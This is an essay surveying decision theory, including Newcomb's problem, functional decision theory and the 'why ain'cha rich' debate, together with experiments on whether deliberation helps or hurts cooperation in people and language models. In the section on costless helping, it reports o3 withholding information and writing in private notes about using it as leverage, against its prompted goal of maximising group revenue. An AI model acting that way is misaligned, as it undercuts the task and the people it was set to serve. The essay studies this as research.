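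The smoking lesion problem seems to favour the causal formula. Suppose a medical condition makes people likely to smoke and to get lung cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. Someone who enjoys smoking gains nothing by abstaining, since that won't remove the condition. The evidential formula seems to recommend abstaining anyway, because smoking would be evidence of the condition. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz is convinced by Arif Ahmed and Huw Price's reply that the formula would recommend this only in highly unusual cases. For example, a person who already feels the urge to smoke may learn nothing more about their health from lighting a cigarette.

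### The hitchhiker's promise

Derek Parfit described a case closer to everyday life in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man's car breaks down in the desert at night. A stranger stops, and the man promises a large reward if the stranger drives him home. He can't pay until they arrive, and his face always shows when he is lying. He also knows he never does anything that is worse for himself. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him, so he can't promise sincerely. The stranger sees this and drives off.

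Suppose the rescue is worth $1 million to him, the reward is $1,000, and the stranger judges 99% of people correctly. On average, people who would pay end up with $989,010, compared with $10,000 for people who wouldn't.

Causal and evidential decision theorists both do badly here. Once the man is home, he knows that the stranger rescued him. Paying can't cause the rescue or give him further evidence of it, so he keeps the $1,000 on either theory. The same happens in Newcomb's problem when both boxes are transparent. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, note that evidential decision theorists who face such cases would pay beforehand to bind themselves to a choice they would later reject. Causal decision theorists would do the same in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, if they had the chance before the prediction. An enforceable contract would save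 the hitchhiker because, like the confession of Schelling's kidnap victim, it would give him a reason to keep his promise.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers taunt two-boxers with the question "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" The philosopher David Lewis, a two-boxer, replied in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". The opaque box was already empty when they chose, so they got all the money there was by taking both boxes.

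Lewis then asked whether one-boxers must at least agree that a predictor can make irrational people rich, and concluded that they needn't. Suppose the predictor announces that he will leave the million for players he expects to make whichever choice is irrational by evidential standards. If taking one box is irrational, players who take one box will probably find the million, which makes taking one box rational by those standards. The same reasoning applies if taking both boxes is irrational. If the two choices tie, neither is irrational, so the predictor never leaves the million. Taking both boxes is then better by $1,000, so the choices don't tie.

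The announcement therefore contradicts itself, whereas a predictor can easily reward what causal decision theorists consider irrational. Lewis called the result a standoff. Each side can consistently keep its view of what the one-boxers' wealth proves.

Evidential decision theorists can still end up poorer than causal ones. Schwarz's *Why ain'cha rich?* describes an example from Frank Arntzenius in which the Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox. A bettor can back the Yankees, to gain $1 or lose $2, or the Red Sox, to gain $2 or lose $1. Before she bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether her bet will win. An evidential decision theorist always backs the Red Sox, because a winning bet on them gains $2 rather than $1 and a losing bet loses $1 rather than $2. She loses 70 cents a game on average, while a causal decision theorist backs the Yankees and gains 70 cents.

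Ahmed answers that only people with the same information face the same choice. Among bettors who hear that they will win, those who back the Red Sox earn more. Schwarz thinks that people face the same choice only if all the relevant facts outside their control are the same, including the contents of the opaque box. Of two players with $1 million in that box, the one who takes both boxes leaves with $1,000 more. He admits that he can't justify this standard without assuming what he wants to prove, but says that his opponents can't justify theirs either.

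### Having wealth and creating it

In *Riches and Rationality*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow looks for a standard that two-boxers could defend. The paper is a dialogue between Erica, a one-boxer, and Chloe, a two-boxer, about a game show whose predictor is right 90% of the time. One-boxers win $900,000 on average and two-boxers win $101,000. Erica judges a choice by how much the people who make it earn in the long run. Chloe objects that Erica simply had more money in front of her.

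Chloe first proposes to hold the opportunities fixed, so that a choice is irrational if the alternative would have earned more in the situations that people who make that choice typically face. By this test one-boxing is irrational, because taking both boxes in a one-boxer's situations would earn $901,000. But Erica reminds her of a game with two doors, where the predictor puts $100 behind the door he expects the player not to open. Chloe's test makes both choices irrational in this game, because the predictor is right 80% of the time, so whichever door the player opens earns $20 on average, while the other would have earned $80.

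Chloe next considers choosing at random, in proportions that make both options look equally good. This works only if the predictor can't foresee the result. In a third game, envelope Y always contains $20, and envelope X contains $100 if the predictor expected the player to take Y, but is otherwise empty. The predictor is right 90% of the time. With her method, Chloe takes X seven times in eight and earns $11.25 on average, while Erica takes Y every time and earns $20. Chloe admits that it makes no sense to choose as if she were unpredictable when she knows that she isn't.

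Her final proposal is to compare the wealth each choice creates, which is what the choice earns minus what the alternative would have earned in the same situations.

| Choice | Average earnings | What the alternative would have earned | Wealth created |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $900,000 | $901,000 | −$1,000 |
| Both boxes | $101,000 | $100,000 | $1,000 |
| Either door | $20 | $80 | −$60 |
| Envelope X | $10 | $20 | −$10 |
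| Envelope Y | $20 | $90 | −$70 |

The rational choice is the one that creates the most wealth or destroys the least. Chloe compares the one-boxer to someone who inherits a fortune, whose wealth doesn't show that they invest well. She also imagines a version where the predictor pays the million into players' bank accounts the day before. Players then gain $1,000 by taking the $1,000 and nothing by leaving it behind.

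This standard gives Chloe an answer for the two boxes and the two doors. For the envelopes it recommends X, which earns half as much as Y. She accepts this because she thinks a rational choice can earn less than an irrational one. Erica isn't persuaded. She agrees that leaving the $1,000 didn't cause the million to be there, but thinks she deserves credit for the million anyway, because her choice was evidence that it was there.

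### Rational agents should win

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, rejects the idea that rational people can predictably lose. His essay *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* sums up this view as "Rational agents should WIN." He distinguishes Newcomb's problem from a case in which a powerful being rewards people for reasoning in a particular way, such as listing their options in English and choosing the last in alphabetical order. Newcomb's predictor rewards anyone he expects to take one box, whatever their reasons.

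Yudkowsky argues that people should not claim to be more rational than someone they envy only for a choice, since they could make the same choice. He quotes a reply from the causal decision theorist James Joyce, whose character Rachel takes the $1,000. Rachel wishes she were the type of person who refuses it, because she would then have had better options, but she still thinks taking the money is right for either type.

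In April 2009, Yudkowsky wrote that he might have to stop using the slogan. Some readers had taken it to mean that anyone who called themselves a rationalist would succeed at everything without effort. He had meant that people who systematically and predictably lose to supposedly irrational rivals should reconsider what they call rational. This version allows for bad luck and for rivals with better resources, but it still counts against two-boxing.

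In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose a theory meant to do well in such cases. They argue that the agent we would expect to do best takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the smoking lesion problem. Their theory treats a decision as the output of a function that the predictor has, in effect, also worked out. The agent considers what would follow from each possible output. If the output were "take both boxes", the predictor would probably have foreseen it and left the opaque box empty, so the agent takes one box. The medical condition doesn't depend on the function, so the agent smokes.

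An agent that follows this theory also pays the stranger in Parfit's story and refuses to pay blackmailers. Suppose a blackmailer demands $50,000 to keep a secret whose exposure would cost the victim $1 million. She approaches only people she expects to pay, and her predictions are right 99% of the time. People who would pay lose $49,500 on average, compared with $10,000 for people who would refuse. But a refuser she approaches by mistake loses $1 million, when paying would have cost $50,000.

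Schwarz considers it insane to refuse in that position, because the victim can no longer avoid being blackmailed. In his own example, the blackmailer demands only $1. With the same million at stake, a policy of refusing would save money on average only if the blackmailer was wrong less than about once in a million times.

A reader replied that functional decision theorists rarely face the situations in which they do worse, and never face them if the predictor is perfect. Schwarz agreed that purely selfish people who follow the theory would often be richer on average. But he thinks it is better to judge a theory by how well it does across many decision problems, however people came to face them. He also describes a case in which he thinks following the theory brings no advantage even on average. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but believes that his father followed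 functional decision theory in the same situation. If the theory recommended having no children, the man might never have existed. Because he values existing, he follows the theory and has children, which makes him miserable.

The theory is also incomplete. An agent has to suppose that a mathematical function has an output that it doesn't have, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to calculate probabilities under an impossible supposition. Schwarz suggests getting some of the same results by changing what agents want. Someone proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in maximises causal expected utility by refusing to pay a blackmailer. Such pride can protect its owner, much as a visible temper protects Jones's briefcase.

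### Testing theories like medicines

In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) compares decision theorists to scientists who test medicines. In Newcomb's problem, the result depends on whether they test an act or a whole theory. A test of acts holds fixed everything the act can't affect, including the contents of the opaque box, so taking both boxes earns $1,000 more. A test of theories starts when the agent adopts a theory, before the prediction is made. The prediction depends on that theory, so agents whose theory recommends taking one box earn more.

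Greene prefers to test theories by their success because he finds it odd to treat rationality as a handicap, but he finds none of the existing success-first theories fully satisfactory. Edward McClennen's agents stick to plans they have already made, which doesn't help them if they first hear of the prediction when they see the boxes. Christopher Meacham's agents act as they would have bound themselves to act before they had any evidence. To work out how they would have bound themselves, they need the probability, given no evidence, that the prediction had not yet been made. Greene doubts that such a probability exists.

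Greene's approach doesn't cover cases where the predictor made his prediction before the player was born, because her choice of theory can't have influenced it. An experiment on such cases would show which kind of person it is best to create, but Greene doesn't count that as a test of how that person should decide.

### When the predictor pays for a theory

Suppose a predictor gives $1 million to everyone who follows causal decision theory, whatever they choose, and then offers everybody another $1,000, which they all take. Causal decision theorists end up with $1,001,000 and everyone else with $1,000. A different predictor could give the million to functional decision theorists. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that any theory earns less than a rival in a problem that rewards people just for using the rival. No theory can therefore earn the most in every problem, and an agent that took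 "rational agents should win" literally would have to change theories whenever the predictor rewarded a different one.

When comparing decision theories, Yudkowsky counts only rewards that depend on people's choices. Greene also excludes problems that reward or punish people for the theory they hold. If someone poisoned every patient who took a flu medicine, he argues, that wouldn't show that the medicine doesn't work, and a demon who kills causal decision theorists likewise doesn't show that their theory is faulty. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that their theory does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on what the agent does or would do. Schwarz replies that causal decision theorists can call Newcomb's problem unfair too, because the player doesn't control what is in the box and the outcome depends on it.

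The standard in Gallow's dialogue doesn't need such an exclusion. It counts only the wealth that a choice caused, so everyone who takes the $1,000 has created $1,000, whatever the predictor gave them beforehand. But this means it also leaves out the one-boxer's million.

A predictor who pays people for being irrational must also use some standard of rationality. If he uses the causal standard, he is Newcomb's predictor. If he rewards whatever the most successful theory forbids, he contradicts himself in the way Lewis described, because a theory that recommended the forbidden choice would be more successful. He can't penalise one-boxers for being rational, but only because they define rationality by the rewards he controls.

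### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

Two-boxers in Newcomb's problem leave with at least $1,000. Oesterheld and Conitzer looked for a case in which a causal decision theorist accepts a deal that loses money on average, even though they could have walked away. In their example, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he wouldn't buy. Both believe her prediction has a 75% chance of being right.

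Whichever box he buys, it contains the $3 only 25% of the time, so he loses $1 − 0.25 × $3, or 25 cents, on average. An evidential decision theorist therefore buys nothing. A causal decision theorist reasons from his beliefs before he chooses. He knows the seller can't have predicted that he would buy both boxes, so at least one contains money, and the probabilities he gives to the two boxes must add up to at least 1. He must therefore give one of them at least a 50% chance of containing $3. He expects to gain at least 50 cents by buying that box, so he buys it, although once he has paid he agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

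They extend the example so that the buyer is sure to lose money. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer knows that he would otherwise buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays the 20 cents. He could have kept all his money by refusing to pay on Monday and not buying a box on Tuesday.

Lewis's reply doesn't cover this case, since the buyer could have had the better outcome by keeping his dollar. Causal decision theorists have several other replies.

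One objection is that a rational buyer would be unpredictable, but the seller only needs to predict slightly better than chance. If she is right 55% of the time and puts in $2.10 instead of $3, the buyer expects to gain at least 5 cents but actually loses 5.5 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that most people follow patterns in rock-paper-scissors that others can exploit, and that a seller can predict a computer program perfectly if she has its code. If the buyer tosses a coin, the seller may not know which box he will buy, but she can leave both empty if she predicts that he will toss it.

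Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, replies that the buyer should use his probabilities at the moment of choice. As he leans towards one box, the other looks better, so he should stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how he will resolve his indecision, he has an even chance of getting the $3 and gains 50 cents on average, while the evidential decision theorist gains nothing. If she can foresee it, no choice is stable. Schwarz sees no appeal in buying a box in that case, but could understand the view that rationality then neither permits nor forbids any of the options.

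Other defences change how the buyer treats risk. Solomon, in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, appeals to risk aversion in a closely related problem, but accepts that it can't be the whole explanation. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that the buyer could consider several sets of probabilities and judge each option by its lowest expected value across them. He would then refuse the boxes here and still take both in Newcomb's problem. They regard their example as devastating for orthodox causal decision theory, but their suggestion shows that it doesn't refute every version that recommends taking both boxes.

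### Predictors that could exist

The statistician Radford Neal argues in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026) that someone could build a predictor for Newcomb's problem with present technology, although philosophers have often dismissed the problem as science fiction. His reason is that the two theories conflict even when predictions are only moderately accurate. Suppose a predictor used facts such as people's ages and the courses they took, and was right 60% of the time. One-boxers would average $600,000 and two-boxers $401,000.

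The player must not know anything that changes how accurate she thinks the prediction is. If she could work out from her own age and courses what the predictor expected, her choice would give her no further evidence about what is in the box, and even an evidential decision theorist would take both. Neal thinks that in realistic cases where the theories conflict, common sense favours taking both boxes, because the player's choice plainly can't change a statistical pattern.

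He reaches the opposite conclusion about a nearly perfect predictor, who he argues would have to simulate each player's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, a player can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. Suppose she thinks the two are equally likely and cares only about the real player's winnings. Taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million if she is the simulation, and loses her $1,000 if she is real. On average it is better by $499,500, even by the causal formula. On this view, causal decision theory is right in both cases, and the one-boxer's intuition is sound only where a simulation is possible.

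Others think that both standard theories misdescribe the problem. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), which studies agents that learn from rewards, claims that neither causal nor evidential agents represent its causal structure accurately. On Neal's account, that structure depends on how the predictor makes his prediction, so a player who knows only that he is 99% accurate doesn't know enough to choose. If he uses statistics, she gains $1,000 by taking both boxes. If he simulates her, she should take one box unless she is more than 99.9% sure that she is the real player.

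## What experiments on people and language models show

Experimenters can test whether people who think harder before choosing end up with more or less money, which is a simpler question than the disputed one of what a player should conclude about Newcomb's problem after careful thought. They have recently run similar tests on language models, because some of these models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

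Many of these experiments use the public goods game. In a typical version, each of four players gets 100 points and either keeps them or puts them into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and splits it equally, so a contribution of 100 returns 50 to every player, including the contributor. A player therefore earns 50 more by keeping the points, whatever the others do. But each player earns 200 if everyone contributes and only 100 if nobody does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma with more than two players.

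A fall in contributions doesn't show whether deliberating raised or lowered a player's own earnings, because that depends on whether the other players stop contributing too. A good test would vary how much the player deliberates, keep the task and partners the same, and report the player's earnings separately from the group's, but few experiments do all three.

### Giving under time pressure

David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak argued in *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (2012) that people are generous by intuition and become selfish when they think. They found that people who decided faster contributed more to a public good. Generous people might decide faster anyway, so the researchers also told some participants to decide within ten seconds and others to wait at least that long. Those who had to hurry gave more. Rand and colleagues suggested that cooperation becomes a habit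 because it usually benefits people in daily life, where they meet again, and that participants who have time to think notice that the laboratory game has no later rounds.

In 2017, 21 laboratories repeated one of the time-pressure experiments, following a plan they had registered in advance. About 66% of the participants told to decide within ten seconds took longer. When the researchers counted everyone, people under time pressure gave 0.4 percentage points less of their money than people who had to wait. When they counted only those who obeyed the time limits, as the original paper did, people under time pressure gave 10.4 points more.

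That second result could appear even if hurrying had no effect. Suppose half of all people naturally decide quickly and give 70% of their money, the other half naturally decide slowly and give 50%, and instructions don't change what anyone gives. The hurried group and the group told to wait then both give 60% on average. If the researchers leave out everyone who missed the ten-second limit, only quick deciders remain in the hurried group, and its average rises to 70%. Nearly everyone can obey an instruction to wait, so the other group still averages 60%.

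Reviews of the wider evidence disagree. Rand's *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (2016) combined 67 studies that used time pressure, distraction and other methods to make people rely on intuition or deliberation. In games without future consequences, people cooperated 17.3% more when they relied on intuition. In games where cooperating could be in a player's own interest, there was no significant difference. *The intuitive cooperation hypothesis revisited* (Kvarven and colleagues, 2020) combined 82 experiments and found a much weaker effect. There was no detectable effect after excluding six experiments that urged participants to rely on emotion rather than reason, an instruction that may also hint at what the experimenter hopes to see.

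Even if deliberation reduces giving in these games, the people who deliberate earn more. With four players and a doubled pot, someone who gives 10% less of their endowment gains 5% of it, while the group as a whole loses 10% of it. Participants also couldn't see how quickly the others had decided, so nobody could win trust by cooperating without calculating.

### When it pays to stop and think

Adam Bear and Rand worked out when intuition should favour cooperation in *Intuition, deliberation, and the evolution of cooperation* (2016). In their model, agents meet in pairs, and each can give up some of its own payoff to help the other. Later consequences make cooperation worthwhile in some encounters, while defecting brings a higher payoff in the rest. An agent acting on intuition can't tell the two kinds apart. It can find out which kind it is in by deliberating, but this reduces its payoff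 by an amount that varies from one encounter to the next.

Suppose a helper loses 1 point and the partner gains 4, and 70% of encounters have later consequences. An agent that cooperates by intuition gains from deliberating only in the other 30%, where it can save 1 point by not helping. Deliberating therefore saves it 0.3 points on average, so it should deliberate when it loses less than 0.3 points by doing so and otherwise cooperate without thinking.

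In Bear and Rand's evolutionary model, when encounters with later consequences are common enough, selection favours agents that cooperate by intuition but defect if they deliberate and realise that an encounter has no later consequences. When encounters with later consequences are rare, selection favours agents that always defect and never deliberate. Bear and Rand found no conditions that favoured agents that defect by intuition and cooperate after deliberating.

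In the example, suppose deliberating reduces an agent's payoff by an amount equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Agents that follow the best rule then earn about 2.69 per encounter when they meet each other. An agent among them that never deliberated would earn 2.64, so the individual does better by deliberating. But if nobody could deliberate, everyone would always cooperate and earn 3. Agents in this model do well by cooperating out of habit only because they deliberate when it takes little from their payoff, and most of the loss from that deliberation falls on their partners.

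### Investors who don't react to losses

The time-pressure studies suggested that quick, intuitive responses might benefit a group. In *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion* (2005), Baba Shiv and colleagues studied a task in which emotional responses reduced people's own earnings. Each participant started with $20 and decided in each of 20 rounds whether to invest $1. If they invested, a coin toss determined whether they lost the dollar or received $2.50. Each invested dollar returned $1.25 on average, so someone who invested in every round could expect to finish with $25, with a 13% chance of finishing below $20.

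The researchers compared 15 patients who had damage to brain areas involved in emotion with 19 healthy people and seven patients with damage elsewhere in the brain. The table's last column shows what each group would have averaged with typical coin tosses, given how often it invested.

| Group | Rounds in which they invested | The same, after a loss | Average final sum | Expected final sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
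| Damage to emotion areas | 83.7% | 85.2% | $25.70 | $24.19 |
| Healthy | 57.6% | 40.5% | $22.80 | $22.88 |
| Damage elsewhere | 60.7% | 37.1% | $20.07 | $23.04 |

The patients earned $2.90 more than healthy people. Luck explains more than half of that difference, but about $1.30 came from the patients investing more often. Healthy people often stopped investing after a loss, although the result of one toss doesn't help predict the next.

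Participants in this experiment had no partners, so the money each person earned is the only measure of success. The experiment doesn't test deliberation directly, because a patient who worked out the odds would have done as well as one who invested every time without thinking. A weak reaction to losses also helps only when a risk is worth taking. In the Iowa gambling task, patients with similar damage do worse than healthy people because they keep choosing cards from decks with large wins and even larger losses.

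### Reasoning models in public goods games

Experimenters can control a language model's reasoning more closely than a person's. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o play one round of Rand and colleagues' four-player game, described above, with 100 trials per condition. It contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly. When they made it write out five or six steps of reasoning first, its contributions fell by about 60%, and with 15 steps it contributed in 33% of trials. Asking it to reconsider its first answer reduced contributions by a similar amount.

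The researchers then compared each company's models that answer directly with its models that reason before answering. The companies have since replaced all of these models, so the results apply to the technology of 2024 and early 2025.

| Models | Contributions in 100 trials, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o and o1 | 96 | 20 |
| Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 100 | 2 |
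| DeepSeek: V3 and R1 | 23 | 0 |
| Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 99 | 93 |

In each of the first three rows, the two models may differ in more than reasoning. The last row, which compares a single model with itself, has the smallest drop.

Partners can't react to each other in a single round, so Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o and o1 agents play ten rounds in groups of four, in every possible mixture. Groups of only GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of only o1 agents earned 740. These figures seem to be the group's total gain above its endowments, since four players who always contributed would gain 4,000. Groups with more o1 agents earned less. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o began by contributing 95% of the time and o1 20%, and the overall contribution rate eventually fell below 50%.

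In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it kept its points more often and still received its share of the pot, but the group as a whole earned less. Whether o1 also earned more than it would have by contributing depends on how much it discouraged the others. If three partners always contribute, a player who never does gains 1,500 points over ten rounds, compared with an average of 983 per player in the groups of GPT-4o. That advantage disappears if the partners contribute less than about 66% of the time. GPT-4o did contribute less after meeting o1, and Li and Shirado conclude that the loss of cooperation ultimately reduced individual earnings too.

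*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a public goods game. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and a group that didn't, then decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute. The researchers multiplied contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally within each group. Agents in the group with rewards and punishments could also spend tokens from a second allowance of 20. A reward cost 1 token and gave its target 1, while a punishment cost 1 token and took 3 from its target. Without punishments, each agent would earn 52 tokens per round if everybody contributed fully and 40 if nobody contributed.

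The table includes what each model's average earnings would have been with the same contributions and no punishments. A reward moves a token from one agent to another, which leaves the average unchanged, but a punishment destroys 4 tokens. Average earnings without punishment are therefore 40 plus 0.6 times the average contribution.

| Model | Average contribution | Average earnings per round | Earnings without punishment |
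|---|---|---|---|
| *Without reasoning* | | | |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 41.4 | 48.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 45.7 | 48.6 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 | 48.2 |
| *With reasoning* | | | |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 37.0 | 47.5 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 41.5 | 46.6 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43.7 | 45.6 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 43.5 | 45.5 |
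| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 | 43.2 |

All seven agents in each game ran on the same model, so no model could exploit a more cooperative one. The reasoning models contributed less, and most of them earned less for both themselves and the group. But three of the five rows for reasoning models show higher earnings than GPT-4o-mini, which lost a lot to punishment.

The three rows for o3-mini come closest to a test of deliberation, because only the amount of reasoning changes. More reasoning raised contributions from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens, the opposite of what the paper's title suggests. But earnings fell from 43.7 to 37.0, because punishment destroyed more tokens than the extra contributions created. There was only one run at high effort, so these differences may be due to chance.

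### The same models with reasoning on and off

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison of each model with and without written reasoning. Seven openly available models played four games: the prisoner's dilemma, the traveler's dilemma, a public goods game and a trust game. After each round there was a 99% chance of another, up to a limit of 500 rounds. The prompts included this probability and an instruction to aim for the highest total reward over time. The agents either reasoned in writing before each decision or gave only the decision. The researchers also varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80.

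The table shows average rewards in two of these settings, with early rounds counting for more. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents earn 200 each per round if both cooperate and 100 if both defect. In the trust game, steady cooperation earns about 10 and steady defection about 4.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma, no past rounds visible: without reasoning | With reasoning | Trust game, 80 past rounds visible: without reasoning | With reasoning |
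|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 200 | 100 | 4.1 | 6.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 178 | 122 | 7.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 188 | 119 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 200 | 114 | 10.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 200 | 130 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 200 | 167 | 7.8 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 200 | 111 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

When agents in the prisoner's dilemma could see no past rounds, reasoning reduced the earnings of all seven models. An agent with no record of earlier rounds can't reward cooperation or punish defection, so its partner does best by defecting. Reasoning led the agents to defect more often, and they all earned less because their partners were reasoning too. Once the agents could see the previous round, nearly all of them cooperated in this game, with or without reasoning.

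In the trust game, the agents could see what their partners had done and expected to meet them again, so defection was no longer the obvious best choice. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round without reasoning but in only 6.9% of rounds with it, and its reward fell by almost half. But Gemma-3-12B and GPT-OSS-120B earned more with reasoning. Average rewards were lower with reasoning in 14 of the 28 combinations of model and game with 80 visible rounds, higher in eight and the same in six. Several of these differences are tiny, and each average comes from only three runs.

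When agents reasoned, seeing more of the past reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time when it could see two past rounds and 20.6% when it could see 80. To test whether the length of the record caused the drop, Liu and colleagues replaced most of an 80-round record in the trust game with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially, which suggests that the past defections in the record caused most of the drop.

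This experiment kept the model and the task the same, but the partners differed because either all the agents in a game reasoned or none did. It therefore measures what happens when everyone reasons. It doesn't show whether a single reasoning agent would have earned more than partners that didn't reason.

### When helping costs nothing

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed the conflict between individual and group interests. Ten agents running the same model completed tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. Agents could request and send pieces for free, and a sender kept its own copy. The researchers prompted them to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds by requesting everything it needed, sending everything others requested and submitting tasks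 immediately.

OpenAI's o3 completed 17% as many tasks as this program, while the less capable o3-mini completed 50%. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 79%. To find the cause, the researchers automated one part of the exchange at a time. When the system answered every request automatically, o3 reached 95%, so it could ask for information and submit tasks. When the system sent the requests and o3 had to answer them, o3 reached only 15%. In 39% of its private notes, o3 wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage.

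The group earned less, and so did the average agent, since each agent earned revenue only from the tasks it completed. No agent gained directly by withholding a piece, though one might have hoped to trade it for something else. The prompt asked the agents to maximise the group's revenue, and agents doing that would have sent the piece, so this result shows that o3 failed to maximise the goal it was given.

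Comparing o3 with o3-mini also reveals little about deliberation, because the two models differ in many ways besides how much they reason. The question in the title has no clear answer from these data either. Among the eight models, performance was almost unrelated to general capability (correlation 0.16).

Yadav and colleagues also added the simple program's rule to the prompt, alongside the goal: request what you need, send what others request, and submit tasks as soon as you can. All eight models completed more tasks with the rule than without it. GPT-5-mini roughly doubled its output, and o3 improved by 83%. Paying agents a tenth of a task's value for each piece they sent nearly tripled o3's output but slightly reduced Claude Sonnet 4's.

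### Generous and extortionist partners

Researchers can keep partners from changing along with the agent by using scripted ones. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had language models play 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against two kinds of scripted partner. The generous kind always rewarded cooperation and often forgave defection. The extortionist kind cooperated just enough to encourage the model to cooperate and exploited it the rest of the time. Each player got 5 points if both cooperated and 3 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 7 and the cooperator got 2.

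The researchers tested three older models that answer directly (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) and three newer ones that can reason before answering (Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2). The older models cooperated with generous partners in 74% of rounds, and the newer ones in 91%. With extortionists, the newer models cooperated in only 18% of rounds, less often than the older ones. The newer models therefore adapted more to their partners' behaviour, rather than simply being more selfish.

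In a second game, cooperating gave each player a higher payoff whatever the other did. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, and some of their explanations showed that they were copying the partner's last move when they had no reason to. The newer reasoning models always cooperated, so in this game they clearly did better for themselves.

The models differed most in the last round of the prisoner's dilemma, where a player has no future cooperation to protect. Against generous partners, GPT-5.2 always defected, Claude 4.6 always cooperated, and Gemini 3's choice depended on the partner's reputation and facial expression, which the researchers also varied. When the partner cooperated in that round, GPT-5.2 earned 7 instead of 5 by defecting, but its partner earned 2 instead of 5, which reduced the pair's total from 10 to 9.

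These results concern cooperation more than total earnings. An agent might earn more from a very forgiving partner by defecting often, so a high rate of cooperation doesn't prove high earnings.

De Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the newer models also differ from the older ones in training and size. When they reduced the newer models' reasoning, those models still did better than the older ones in the game where cooperating always pays, so some of the improvement may come from training. The instructions differed too. The newer models had to explain every decision, while the older ones did so only in a separate set of games. The researchers note that asking a model for an explanation can change what it does.

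### More reasoning and better reasoning

We need to know a model's goal before we can call its choice a mistake. Li and Shirado explained to their models how the points worked but did not tell them to earn as many as possible. They added that everything else, including future interaction, was uncertain. For an agent that cares about the other players, contributing may have been the best choice. When GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning, it sometimes added a goal that was not in the instructions. In one five-step example, the last step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". Some of the fall in contributions may therefore reflect a change of goal.

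Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also left the goal unstated. They tested two of their models with different game settings and with a prompt written as a story, and Llama-3.3-70B still cooperated while o1-mini still defected. This makes it less likely that one particular wording produced the difference, but both models may still have inferred some goal from every version.

The models' training data probably also includes writing about these games. A model that defects may be repeating the standard solution of the public goods game instead of predicting what its partners will do. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, agents whose cooperation collapsed over time were much more likely than cooperative ones to cite Nash equilibrium to justify their choices. Li and Shirado didn't tell their models how many rounds there would be, partly because the models might have learned from published research that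 cooperation is beneficial in repeated games.

Language models may still recognise the prisoner's dilemma when it is presented as a different story. De Melo and colleagues described it as a choice between investing in a green or a blue project, but the explanations they quote from all three newer models mention "tit-for-tat". A model that recognises the game can follow a well-known rule without estimating how this particular partner will respond.

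When a model aims only to maximise its own points, reasoning sometimes leads it to the correct choice. Such a model is right to keep its points in a one-round public goods game and to defect in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma, even if the group earns less. Llama-3.3-70B's losses in the trust game are harder to justify, because its partners could respond to its choices and another round was almost certain. In that game, reasoning seems to have made the agents worse at maximising their own reward.

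The content of the reasoning matters as well as its length. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning from the public goods game that focused on long-term consequences. When the model could see 80 past rounds, its cooperation rate in that game rose from 50% to almost 100%. The rate also rose from 35% to 100% in the trust game and from 17% to 96% in the traveler's dilemma, neither of which was in the training examples. The researchers chose the examples for their style of reasoning, not their final decision, but 98% ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate as well as to think ahead.

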